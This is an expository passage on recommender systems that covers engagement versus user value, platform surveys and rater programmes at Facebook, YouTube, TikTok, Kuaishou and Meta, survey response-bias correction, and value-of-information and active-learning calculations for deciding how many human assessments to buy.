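Platforms want return visits partly because sustained use typically brings in more revenue than short-term interactions, as *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) notes. The paper reports improved long-term retention in an online experiment with 24 million users. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) examines which behaviours within a session predict later visits. After the researchers accounted for how much content people had seen, saving items and engaging deeply with varied content still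 predicted more later visits, while several shallower signals predicted fewer. These findings are useful for retention, but neither study considers that return visits might not reflect value to the user. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform can increase its number of daily users by making every session more moreish.

### Comparing what people choose with how they rate it

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) extends this work by adding explicit ratings. It gives each item two hidden scores, enrichment (what the user really wants from it) and temptation. Choices and ratings both reflect a mixture of the two, but the model assumes that ratings give more weight to enrichment, because rating something usually involves more thought than choosing it.

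Suppose a choice score is 25% enrichment and 75% temptation, and a rating is the reverse. A documentary with an enrichment of 4 and a temptation of 1 gets a choice score of 1.75 and a rating of 3.25. A reality show with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 4 gets a choice score of 3.25 and a rating of 1.75. Someone who knew the percentages could calculate each programme's enrichment and temptation from its choice score and rating, but the operator has to estimate the percentages as well.

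Under the model, an operator also shouldn't always recommend the most enriching items, because a recommendation helps only if the user picks it over whatever else she could be doing. One author rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. The operator should therefore balance how enriching an item is against how likely the user is to choose it. Sometimes the best recommendation is dull enough that she returns to something more valuable, such as revising for an exam.

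This method did better than ranking by clicks or by ratings in simulations, including one based on real MovieLens ratings. But MovieLens doesn't record which films people turned down, so Anwar and colleagues simulated the clicks. They also assumed the ratings measured enrichment perfectly. The result shows the method works if its assumptions are true, but doesn't test whether they are.

### Why more behaviour cannot test the assumption

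More data may not be enough to check these assumptions, even for an operator with a billion log entries. Suppose that in one world users do not value 5% of the posts they retweet, and press "See less often" on 4% of those. In another, they do not value 40% of the posts they retweet, and press it on 0.5% of those. In both worlds, users press the button on 0.2% of retweeted posts. If all other recorded behaviour also matches, the operator cannot tell the two worlds apart from the logs, however many entries they contain. Maghakian and colleagues cite a general proof that no method can learn a hidden reward from feedback without some assumption about how the two are related.

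More data doesn't average out the bias towards quick reactions either. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), that bias is especially strong where people consume a lot of content.

Behaviour can still prove a set of assumptions wrong, as the negative probabilities did at Twitter. An operator can also experiment, for example by adding a pause before the next video to see whether people carry on. The pause may make their choices more deliberate, but inferring value from those choices requires assuming that more deliberate choices are better.

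In the retweet example, a small survey would show which world the operator is in. If the operator asked 100 people whether they valued a post they had retweeted, and they answered honestly, about 5 would say no in the first world and about 40 would in the second.

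## Asking people: surveys and raters in working recommenders

Large platforms already run surveys like the one of 100 retweeters, but far larger, and use the answers to help rank items for everyone. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of practitioners and academics. Five of the seven platforms that took part said they already used surveys about individual items.

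### Four ways to ask

The simplest method is a one-tap survey in the feed. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" below some videos as they play. Viewers can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" without stopping the video (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*).

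A next-day questionnaire gives people longer to think and can cover more than one item. Some platforms wait until a user's next session to ask about the previous one. A paid panel can provide more detail, because people who have agreed to spend half an hour, like those in the Twitter audit, can judge many items and explain their answers.

Trained raters judge items against written guidelines. In a 2021 post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube explains that its evaluators consider whether a video delivers what it promises, what expertise its subject requires and what reputation the speaker has. A model then learns to reproduce their judgements for every video on the site. (Language models may take over some of this work.)

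| Method | Main cost | Delay | Depth | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tap survey | Interruption | Seconds | One question about one item | Users willing to tap |
| Next-day questionnaire | Interruption and users' time | Hours or days | A few questions, often about a session | Users who came back |
| Paid panel | Payments to participants | Days or weeks | Many items, with reasons | People who join panels |
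| Trained raters | Wages and training | Days or weeks | A check against a written standard | The rater, applying the operator's rules |

Raters can check facts that a viewer doesn't know, so their verdicts are closer to informed judgement. YouTube gives the example of someone who is very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. The company does not want to recommend the video, so it puts the raters' verdict above the viewer's. But a rater can't tell whether a particular viewer was glad to have spent ten minutes on an accurate video.

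Operators can also ask about a whole week or the whole platform. Meta has asked people whether they experienced bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days. Such answers can reveal harassment that software misses because recognising it depends on knowing the relationship between the people involved. Broader questions, about outcomes such as well-being and polarisation, are much less useful for comparing rankings. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically shift these outcomes by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. They cite an internal Facebook survey of 100,000 people in 2018, which found no difference in general well-being between users whose feeds had been changed to favour "meaningful social interactions" and a group that had gone without the change for six months.

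### From answers to a ranking

An operator who wants to rank by survey answers must first choose which recommendations to ask about. Random choice helps because a small fraction of users produces most of the likes and comments, and a random survey can also reach the others. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, which makes the answers better informed but leaves out videos that people reject immediately. At Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) avoided this gap in *Retentive Relevance* by also asking about skipped videos.

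The second step is collecting the answers, which are scarce. Kuaishou asks about roughly 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of its requests get a response, so a million views produce fewer than about 100 answers.

Next, the operator trains a value predictor, a model that estimates what people would have said about items they weren't asked about. Engineers usually simplify the survey answers before training. Bakhshi and colleagues counted the top two answers on a five-point question as positive and the bottom two as negative. They discarded neutral answers because these had made the model less accurate. The predictor's inputs can include the main ranking model's own predictions, such as the chance of a like. The predictor then only has to learn how those predictions relate to survey answers, which takes far less data than learning about videos and viewers directly.

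If engineers mix survey answers into the main model's training data, the behavioural records can outweigh them. Kuaishou's engineers therefore added a small set of parameters that only survey answers can change. The main model uses these parameters, and a further training objective pushes it to rank videos that users said satisfied them above videos that users said did not.

YouTube holds back some survey answers from training and checks its predictions against them. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's answers. Suppose people find half of all posts worthwhile, and a platform uses a model with that correlation to select the half with the highest predicted value. People would find 60% of the selected posts worthwhile, and 40% of the rest. That advantage is modest for one post, but it adds up over the many posts in a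 feed.

The fourth step is to add the predictions to the scoring formula. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) give TikTok's version in *USM*:

final score = other scores + sum, over survey answers, of (weight of the answer × its predicted probability)

The other scores include predicted likes and follows. An answer such as "I don't like it" needs a negative weight.

Bakhshi and colleagues change the ranking only when the predictor is fairly confident. A video gets a fixed boost if its predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76. It gets a penalty if that chance is below 0.38, and the penalty grows with the shortfall. If the boost were 0.05 and the penalty half the shortfall (both figures are invented), a video at 0.80 would gain 0.05, one at 0.50 would keep its score, and one at 0.20 would lose 0.09. The team set the lower threshold so that about 60% of penalties would be correct, which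 means roughly two in five fall on videos the user would have rated positively.

Finally, the operator runs an A/B test, which gives the new ranking to a random group of users and compares them with a group that keeps the old one. Tests used to decide whether to launch a feature usually last one or two weeks. Some companies also withhold new features from a small group of users for six to twelve months to measure long-term effects.

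### What the companies report

Facebook was using surveys to study viral posts by 2015 (Tas and Chiraphadhanakul, 2015, *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories*). In 2019 it began asking people, "Is this post worth your time?" and announced that predicted answers would help rank links, and later photos and videos (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019, *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*). It also asked people to list their closest friends, looked for behaviour that distinguished those friends, such as appearing in the same photos, and used it to predict whose posts each user wanted. In 2021 Facebook announced questions about whether posts were inspirational and which topics people wanted to see less of (Gupta, 2021, *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*).

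None of these announcements gives the number of respondents or the changes that resulted. According to an internal document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, including predicted "worth your time" answers in the ranking of political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12% in a 15-day test in 2020. Facebook has kept the question, which Meta's *Ranking and content* lists among the sources of its ranking predictions.

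YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts the time they spend on a video as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five stars, and a model predicts ratings for everyone else. Arab News called the survey "massive and ongoing", but YouTube's post doesn't say how many responses it received or report any measured effect on satisfaction. Mozilla, the foundation behind Firefox, has disputed the company's account and argued that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being.

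TikTok asks some users whether they liked a recent video and others whether a video is suitable for the platform. Users who consider a video unsuitable can choose a reason, such as hateful or sexually suggestive content. Kuaishou trained a model on survey responses and tested it for seven days in two parts of its service.

In *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Meta describes asking randomly chosen viewers of its short videos, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" It collects thousands of answers a day. Meta's earlier rules for guessing people's interests had a precision of 48.3%, so viewers agreed with fewer than half of the matches the rules identified. A model trained on the survey answers raised precision to 63.2% and found 66.1% of the true matches, up from 45.4%. Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users.

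Bakhshi and colleagues asked viewers how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and tested the resulting model for 14 days.

| System | Answers and complaints | Engagement | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | "Inappropriate" answers −2.1%, reports −1.8%, dislikes −2.6% | – | Gain in daily users claimed |
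| Kuaishou, two settings | "Satisfied" +0.9% and +0.5%, "dissatisfied" −0.7% and −1.1% | Watch time +0.6% and +0.5% | Seven-day measure +0.04% in both |
| Meta, interest question | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% | Total engagement +5.2% | Gain claimed, no figure |
| Meta, return question | "Not interested" −2.6%, reported content −1.4% | Like rate +0.17% | Sessions per user +0.03% |

The companies reported all these figures themselves, and none of the four publications includes an outside check. The effects are also hard to compare. Meta's post does not explain what was already in the baseline ranking for its interest question, so the larger gains aren't evidence of a better method.

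Kuaishou and Meta trained their models to predict answers to a question, then measured success by answers to the same question, so the rise in favourable answers is weaker evidence than it appears. A recommender can learn to show videos that get "satisfied" taps without benefiting users, just as it can learn to get clicks. Asking the same users a different question a day later would be a more independent test. TikTok's fall in reports and dislikes is useful evidence because users made those complaints outside the survey.

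In models that already used a person's recent activity, adding their answer to the question about returning raised the accuracy of predicting who would come back the next day from 78% to 83%. Adding answers about whether a video was worth the viewer's time, or matched their interests, made no significant difference. This seems to conflict with Meta's claim that ranking by interest answers improved retention, but both results could be right. One answer about one video may do little to predict whether the viewer returns the next day, while the effects of changing every video in the feed could add up.

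A survey answer can predict return visits well without measuring user value, as the students who felt trapped on TikTok show. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish longer-run value to users.

### Who answers, and how to correct for it

People who answer surveys are not a random sample of those who see them. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) reports that on a large recommender at Google, where users answered roughly 2% of surveys, response rates were higher where satisfaction scores were higher. A model trained on the raw answers will therefore tend to overestimate satisfaction among people who rarely respond.

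The standard correction gives more weight to answers from people who were unlikely to answer. Suppose an app sends 10,000 surveys, half to frequent users and half to occasional ones, and gets these invented results:

| | Surveys | Response rate | Answers | Satisfied answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 5,000 | 3% | 150 | 120 |
| Occasional users | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 25 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 145 |

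The raw satisfaction rate is 145 out of 200, or 72.5%. Each answer from a frequent user represents about 33 surveys (1/0.03), and each from an occasional user represents 100 (1/0.01). With those weights, the 120 satisfied frequent users represent 4,000 surveys and the 25 satisfied occasional users 2,500. The corrected rate is 6,500 out of 10,000, or 65%.

Google's model applies this method to individuals. One part predicts the chance that a user will answer a survey about an item, using information about the user, the item and the situation. The part that predicts satisfaction then divides its error on each answer by that chance, so that answers from people who seldom respond count more.

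Very large weights are risky because one careless tap from someone with a 0.1% chance of answering would count as 1,000 survey responses. The Google team therefore capped the weights and accepted some remaining bias. In a live test, the corrected model reduced unsatisfying engagement overall. Results improved most among users who rarely answered surveys and worsened slightly among those who answered most. TikTok uses a similar correction, and the number of surveys people have answered before is one of its most useful predictors of whether they will answer.

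The correction works only if people with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to answer whether or not they are satisfied. Suppose instead that satisfied occasional users answer 2% of the time and dissatisfied ones 0.67% of the time. If 1,250 of the 5,000 occasional users are satisfied, the app will get 25 satisfied and 25 dissatisfied answers. The table would look the same, but the true satisfaction rate would be 25% among occasional users instead of 50%, and 52.5% overall. No reweighting by recorded characteristics can reveal this. The operator would have to get answers from people who normally ignore surveys, for instance by paying a random sample of them.

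Random assignment doesn't solve the problem either, because a new ranking can change who answers, as *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied under both rankings, and satisfied and dissatisfied users both answer at a rate of 2% under the old one. If the new ranking raises only the satisfied users' response rate, to 3%, measured satisfaction rises from 60% to 69%.

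### How the question shapes the answer

Timing affects what an answer measures. The viewer who binged on a thriller might well have given the fourth episode five stars at the time. Facebook says it collects "worth your time" answers mostly outside the moment of reaction. Asking later brings answers closer to reflective judgement, but people forget details, and a questionnaire in the next session misses anyone annoyed enough to leave for good.

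Small changes in wording affect answers too. Practitioners at the workshop had often found large differences between asking whether a post made the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low standard, and an operator learns little if nearly everything meets it. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

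A company can also choose the wording that produces the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Publishing the rejected questions and their results would make this harder.

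People may also describe themselves as they would like to be, as the user who saved a lecture on Roman law may have done. To get around this, survey researchers have long asked respondents about "people" in general rather than about themselves, but what most people would enjoy is a poor guide to what that user enjoyed.

Lastly, survey questions interrupt users, which Li and colleagues give as a reason for asking about so few videos. Frequent requests could annoy users, or train them to tap anything to make the question go away. An operator can measure the annoyance by asking some randomly chosen users and leaving others alone. *When a voice assistant asks for feedback*, published by Amazon, used this design to study customers' reactions. To detect careless tapping, the operator could repeat a question about the same item and see how often the answers agree.

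### Why a company would pay

Companies have a good commercial reason to rank by engagement. In the 2020 experiments with Facebook and Instagram, switching people to a roughly chronological feed reduced time spent by 20% and 10% respectively over three months. Several platforms told the workshop about similar tests in which time spent and retention stayed lower for months or years. The rankings in these tests also used measures of quality, so the difference can't be attributed to predicted engagement alone.

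Measures of quality can raise retention further, but the benefit may arrive late. Facebook removed some quality terms, including those that demoted clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group. A two-week test could have led either company to the wrong choice.

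Neither of these changes relied on users' survey answers. Several platforms at the workshop said that predictions from at least one of their item surveys correlated with long-term retention, but predictions from other surveys had not. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. The Kuaishou and Meta tests have since provided some, though they lasted only one or two weeks and the gains were tiny. For a platform with 100 million daily users, a gain of 0.04% is about 40,000 more people on an average day. That could easily justify sending a few thousand one-tap questions, which cost almost nothing to send.

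Published results probably make the business case for surveys look better than it is. Kuaishou and Meta both report that satisfaction and engagement rose together, but companies have little reason to launch or publicise a ranking that pleased people and led them to close the app sooner. Where the two goals conflict, a company that earns money from attention would need another reason to follow the surveys. Cunningham and colleagues list several reasons platforms already care about quality, including ethical conviction and pressure from advertisers and regulators.

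Small operators also have too few users to detect small gains in retention. Suppose that 70% of an app's users return the next day, and a survey-based ranking raises that rate by a relative 0.04%, to 70.028%. The operator would need about 42 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by simply comparing return rates. Better statistical methods would reduce that number, but a service with 100,000 users would still have too few. Such a service could still learn from a few hundred survey answers which items its users value, but it would have to pay for those answers without proof that they improve retention.

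## What one more human assessment is worth

A small service that can't expect proof of higher retention needs another way to decide whether to pay for human assessments, and how many to buy. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) gives a general method, which is to buy information when the expected improvement in a decision is worth more than the information costs. That expected improvement, before subtracting the cost, is called the value of information.

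A human assessment can improve a decision only by changing it. If an app would show the same article no matter what its readers said, asking them is worth nothing for that decision, even if their answers are accurate.

### Knowing for certain

In the reading app from the first section, the explainer was worth 0.02 units more per showing than the alarming story, but the operator didn't know that. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 30% chance the explainer is better by 0.02 units per showing and a 70% chance it is worse by the same amount. The app has 100,000 showings left, so the right choice is worth 2,000 units more than the wrong one (0.02 × 100,000).

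Without further information, the app should show the story. Switching to the explainer has a 30% chance of gaining 2,000 units and a 70% chance of losing 2,000, an expected loss of 800.

Now suppose the operator could find out for certain which article is better. There is a 70% chance of learning that the story is better, in which case the app carries on as before and gains nothing. There is a 30% chance of learning that the explainer is better, in which case the app switches and gains 2,000 units:

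value of perfect information = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2,000 = 600 units

No real survey can be worth more than this figure, so Raiffa and Schlaifer use it as a limit on spending. If an assessment costs 10 units, the operator should never plan to buy more than 60. The calculation uses only the difference in value between the articles, which they note is often much easier to estimate than the full value of each.

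### An answer that may be wrong

Suppose a reader compares the two articles and picks the better one 80% of the time, whichever it is. In 1,000 decisions like this one, the explainer would be better in 300, and the reader would correctly pick it in 240 of them. It would be worse in the other 700, and the reader would wrongly pick it in 140. An app that switches whenever the reader picks the explainer therefore gains 2,000 units 240 times and loses 2,000 units 140 times:

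value of one assessment = 2,000 × (240 − 140) / 1,000 = 200 units

Raiffa and Schlaifer call this the expected value of sample information. Subtracting the expected cost gives the net gain, which is 190 units at a price of 10. Their rule is to buy when the net gain is positive and, if several purchases are possible, to choose the one with the largest net gain.

If the reader is right with probability *r*, the same calculation gives 2,000 × (0.3*r* − 0.7(1 − *r*)), which simplifies to

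value of one assessment = 2,000 × (r − 0.7)

or zero if that is negative, since the operator can ignore the answer. The operator is already 70% sure that the story is better, so an answer that is right less than 70% of the time should not change its mind.

### When one is worthless and three are not

Suppose readers are right only 65% of the time, which is more realistic for a quick tap on a phone. The table gives the results that favour the explainer, again in 1,000 decisions.

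| Readers who pick the explainer | Cases where it is better | Cases where it is worse | Average gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 1 | 195 | 245 | −100 |
| 2 out of 2 | 126.75 | 85.75 | +82 |
| 2 out of 3 | 133.1 | 167.2 | −68 |
| 3 out of 3 | 82.4 | 30.0 | +105 |

Even if one reader picks the explainer, it is still more likely to be the worse article (245 cases against 195). The app should keep showing the story whatever one reader says, so one assessment is worth 0.

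The probability that two readers both pick the better article is 0.65 × 0.65, or 42.25%, and the probability that both pick the worse one is 12.25%. If both pick the explainer, it is better in 126.75 cases and worse in 85.75, so the app should switch. If they disagree, their answers cancel out. Two assessments are therefore worth 82 units. With three assessments, the app should switch only if all three readers pick the explainer, because a two-to-one result is no stronger evidence than a single answer. Three assessments are worth about 105 units.

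At 10 units each, three assessments cost 30 and bring a net gain of about 75. An operator that considers one purchase at a time would never buy them, because each time it would compare a value of 0 with a price of 10 and decline.

Four assessments are worth 161 units, because three favourable answers out of four are enough to justify switching. If the operator has to order all the assessments at once, the net gain is largest with 18, which are worth about 433 units and cost 180.

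Buying assessments one at a time can save money. An operator that has decided to buy at most three can stop as soon as one reader picks the story, because it can no longer get the three favourable answers it needs. It would then buy about 1.65 on average, lowering the expected cost from 30 units to 16.5 without reducing the value.

These figures assume that readers make mistakes independently. If the readers share a bias, perhaps because only frequent users answer surveys, the second and third answers add less than the table implies. If all three always give the same answer, three assessments are worth no more than a single assessment, which is worth nothing in this case.

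### Where to spend the money

The value of three assessments is proportional to the number of showings left. It comes to 0.0010475 units per showing, so the purchase breaks even when

0.0010475 × remaining showings = 30

or at about 28,600 showings. With a million showings left, the same three answers would be worth about 1,050 units and would still cost 30. An operator should therefore ask first about the slots that the most people will see, and ask early. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, make the same point about learning systems that pay to see their rewards: the value of information falls as time runs out, while the price of a query stays the same. But traffic can't rescue a single answer that is right 65% of the time. It is worth nothing with a million showings left because it still wouldn't change the choice.

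An answer can be worth buying if the operator is unsure which article is better. If it thought each article equally likely to be better, one such answer would be worth 300 units. If it thought the explainer had only a 10% chance of being better, even three answers would be worth nothing. An overconfident operator will therefore see no reason to buy the answers that could show it to be wrong. To guard against this, it can have people assess a few randomly chosen recommendations and check how often their answers contradict its ranking.

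The value of assessment also depends on how much the articles could differ. If they could differ by only 0.002 units per showing, perfect information would be worth 60 units and three assessments about 10. In practice the assessments would probably be worth even less, because readers find small differences harder to detect. Assessment is most useful for items whose estimated values are close but whose true values may be far apart, because a little evidence can reverse the choice and the reversal may be worth a lot.

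One careful assessment can be worth more than several careless ones. A single assessment that is right 80% of the time is worth 200 units, while five that are each right 65% of the time are worth 181 units together. The operator should therefore be willing to pay more than five times as much for the careful assessment as for one careless one.

Dividing a small budget equally can also waste it. Suppose the app has three explainers, each with a 30% chance of being better than the story, and each assessment is right 65% of the time. One assessment of each explainer would be worth nothing, but three assessments of the same explainer would be worth 105 units. Frazier and Powell (2010) describe this effect in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*. When there are many identical alternatives, ignoring some completely and concentrating on the rest is often better.

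### Is a little information always worthless?

The economists Radner and Stiglitz observed in 1984 that the first small amount of information may have no value. According to *Free Information Acquisition* (2023), this almost always holds unless the decision-maker starts out indifferent between the options, because a weak signal changes beliefs too little to change the choice.

Whitmeyer (2024) replies in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information and on what form it takes. He proves that if a decision-maker can choose the most useful form for a given amount, even the first small amount has some value and later amounts never add more than earlier ones. If the information comes in the least useful form, a small amount is almost always worthless.

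In the app's case, suppose an assessment gives the correct answer 6% of the time and "don't know" the other 94%. By a standard measure, the expected fall in entropy (uncertainty), this provides slightly less information than an assessment that always gives an answer but is right only 65% of the time. Yet the first assessment is worth 36 units (6% of 600) and the second is worth nothing. Assessors who are rarely sure, but reliable when they are, can therefore be more useful than assessors who always guess, so an operator should let people say they don't know.

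### The knowledge gradient

An operator with thousands of items can't work out every possible series of questions and answers. A common shortcut is to use the knowledge gradient, the expected improvement in the final choice from one more observation. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) traces the method to Frazier and others in 2008 and describes it as a rule that always picks the observation with the largest expected increase in knowledge.

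The formula is simple when beliefs and errors follow bell curves. Let *m* be the estimated gap between an item and its best rival, and let *s* be the standard deviation of the change that the observation is likely to make to the item's estimate. Then *s*² equals the variance of the operator's belief now minus its variance after the observation, and

knowledge gradient = s × f(−m/s), where f(z) = zΦ(z) + φ(z)

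Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the curve's height at *z*. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) shows that the result rises with uncertainty and falls as the gap widens. The formula gives a value per later decision, so an app has to multiply it by the number of showings left.

On its own, the knowledge gradient accounts for only the next purchase. *Improving the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm* (2023) notes that such rules are not optimal in general unless just one round remains. *Optimal Learning* warns that noisy observations, especially those with only two outcomes, tend to produce an S-shaped curve, in which the second or third observation adds more than the first. It compares relying on a single success-or-failure result to judging a baseball player by one at bat.

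The remedy is to calculate the value of repeating an observation several times. Suppose readers now rate the difference between the articles on a scale. The operator's best guess is that the explainer is worse by 0.008 units per showing, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and each reader's rating has a standard deviation of 0.06. Three ratings would cut the variance of the operator's belief from 0.0004 to 0.0003, so *s* is 0.01, −*m*/*s* is −0.8 and *f* is about 0.12. The ratings are worth 0.0012 units per showing, or 120 units over 100,000 showings.

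| Ratings | Total value | Value per rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 80 | 39.9 |
| 3 | 120 | 40.1 |
| 4 | 153 | 38.2 |

If a rating costs 35 units, a rule that considers only the next rating buys nothing, although buying three would bring a net gain of 15. The corrected rule chooses what to observe next by the highest value per rating, here 40.1. It then buys one rating and recalculates before deciding whether to buy another.

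Under the corrected rule, two of the 65% assessments are worth an average of 41 units each, so the operator buys the first for 10. The first is worth buying because its result could make the second useful. If the first reader picks the explainer, the operator's belief that the explainer is better rises from 30% to 44%, and the next assessment is worth about 186 units.

Tolpin and Shimony (2009), in *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization*, met the same problem when choosing settings for industrial imaging machines. Their one-step rule almost never measured a highly uncertain option, even when that option was likely to prove the best after enough measurements. In simulations with two options, one of known value, and up to five measurements, a similar remedy reduced regret in 15 of the 16 reported combinations of noise and cost and made no difference in the other. With four options,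 it did very slightly worse in two combinations. The remedy evaluates repeated measurements of only one option at a time, so it can still miss the value of measuring several together.

### What an assessment costs

Payment is the easiest cost to count. Participants in the Twitter audit earned a little over 50 cents per tweet, and expert judgement can cost far more. Schulze and Evans imagine a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap but each additional patient costs £5,000 because doctors have to evaluate the outcome.

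A one-tap survey may involve no payment, but it interrupts people who never answer. At Kuaishou fewer than 2% of requests get a response, so each answer requires at least 50 interruptions. If each interruption causes 0.2 units of annoyance, 50 of them cause 10 units, the figure used in the example. Total annoyance can grow faster than the number of requests, since a tenth question in one evening is probably more irritating than the first. If the questions drive people away, the operator also has fewer showings in which to use what it learned.

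An answer is worth less the later it arrives. If the app fills 10,000 showings a day and three answers take two days to arrive, they can improve only 80,000 showings instead of 100,000, and their value falls from 105 units to 84. After about a week, they are no longer worth 30. Buying answers one at a time saves money but lengthens the delay. The operator could instead keep raters ready to answer at once, but *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) points out that having people on call is itself costly.

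### A common unit for cost and value

All of these calculations subtract a cost from a gain in user value, which makes sense only if both are in the same unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer argue that the unit need not be money. A clinic director could use the number of patients cured to measure both the benefit of a better drug and the cost of testing it. A manager could estimate how many dollars she would pay to avoid an administrative annoyance and add that to the other costs. Their method also requires that each additional unit matter about as much as the last over the range involved.

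For the reading app, pricing an assessment at 10 units implies an exchange rate between user value and money. If an assessment costs 50 cents, one unit of user value is worth 5 cents to the operator, and a click on the explainer, worth 0.5 units to the reader, is worth 2.5 cents. An operator that valued the same click at a quarter of a cent would have to price each assessment at 100 units, so three assessments would cost 300 units and gain 105.

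This premise is hard to defend, because the company pays the 50 cents while its readers get most of the benefit. A company that counts only its own revenue might value a worthwhile click at close to zero, and one that cares about its readers has no market price to use. Asking readers what they would pay is also a problem, because a dollar matters more to some of them than to others.

The operator can still decide without settling on an exact exchange rate. Three assessments cost $1.50 and are worth about 105 units, so they are worth buying if a unit is worth more than about 1.4 cents, or equivalently if a click on the explainer is worth more than about 0.7 cents. If every rate the operator finds reasonable is well above or well below that threshold, the choice is clear. Near the threshold, the expected net gain or loss is small, so getting the rate wrong costs little.

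## Scheduling assessments while the recommender learns

The operator in the last section bought its assessments before choosing an article. A recommender that is still learning has to do both at once. Each time it fills a slot, it can show the item that looks best or try another, and it can ask the user about the item or leave them alone. Krueger and colleagues, who presented this problem at a workshop in 2016, call it active reinforcement learning. (Reinforcement learning means learning from rewards by trial, and the bandit problem is its simplest form.)

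At each step, the learner chooses an action and also chooses whether to pay a query cost, *c*, to see the reward. If it doesn't pay, it still receives the reward but doesn't find out how large it was. A reader who wastes ten minutes on a poor article has wasted them whether or not the app asks about it. The aim is therefore to maximise all rewards, seen and unseen, minus the cost of the queries. For an app with a fixed set of articles:

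regret = sum, over all showings, of (average reward of the best article − reward received + c if the app asked)

If *c* is zero, this is an ordinary bandit problem. If *c* is very large, the app should never ask and should rely on its initial estimates. For values in between, the app should show an article with a lower estimated value only when it also asks about that article, because showing it without asking provides no new information.

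### Why the usual methods never ask

Many bandit algorithms are optimistic, meaning they add a bonus to the estimated reward of options with little data, then choose the option with the highest total. In an ordinary bandit problem, each trial reveals a reward, which corrects the estimate and shrinks the bonus. With a query cost *c*, every option has two versions, such as "show the explainer" and "show the explainer and ask". The second always scores exactly *c* less, so the algorithm never picks it. Without those answers, the bonus never shrinks, and the app may keep showing the explainer indefinitely.

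*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor that has a small coin near the starting point and a large coin at the far end. The learner can see what the coins are worth only after pushing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic learner expects both coins to be equally valuable, so it keeps taking the nearer one without pushing the button. The best plan is to go straight to the large coin without pushing the button, but the learner can discover that plan only by first pushing the button and taking the penalty.

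Thompson sampling, another popular method, draws one plausible set of average rewards at random from the learner's beliefs and acts as if that set were true. It fails for the same reason, because requesting an assessment is a waste if the rewards are already treated as known. Schulze and Evans add that algorithms that learn the value of each action from experience also fail, because they learn that requesting an assessment is always worse than not requesting one.

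### How many questions to ask

Suppose an app has two articles and *n* showings. It asks *m* questions early on, then shows whichever article looks better for the rest of the time. Let the unit of reward be the standard deviation of a single answer. After *m* answers, the app's estimate of the gap between the articles is off by roughly 1/√*m*. If the true gap is much larger than that, the app will almost certainly pick the right article, and if it is much smaller, a mistake costs little. The worst case is a gap about as large as the error, which makes the expected loss over all the showings roughly *n*/√*m*. Ignoring constants:

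total cost = cm + n/√m

More questions raise the first term and lower the second. The total is smallest where one more question costs as much as it saves, which is where *c* = *n*/(2*m*<sup>3/2</sup>). Hence:

m = (n/2c)<sup>2/3</sup>

| Showings | Questions at c = 1 | Share of showings | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 | 2.9% | 880 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,300 | 0.63% | 18,900 |
| 100,000,000 | 136,000 | 0.14% | 407,000 |

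With a hundred times as much traffic, it is worth asking only about 22 times as many questions, so the share of showings with a question falls as the service grows. At the best *m*, the remaining mistakes cost twice as much as the questions.

Total cost therefore grows in proportion to *n*<sup>2/3</sup>, while the worst-case regret of an ordinary bandit problem grows only with *n*<sup>1/2</sup>. Krueger and colleagues attribute the difference to the cost of telling two similar options apart. If two articles differ by 0.01, it takes about 10,000 trials to find out which is better. In an ordinary bandit problem, each trial of the worse article loses 0.01, so the total loss is about 100 at most. If each trial also requires an answer that costs 1, the answers cost about 10,000 in total.

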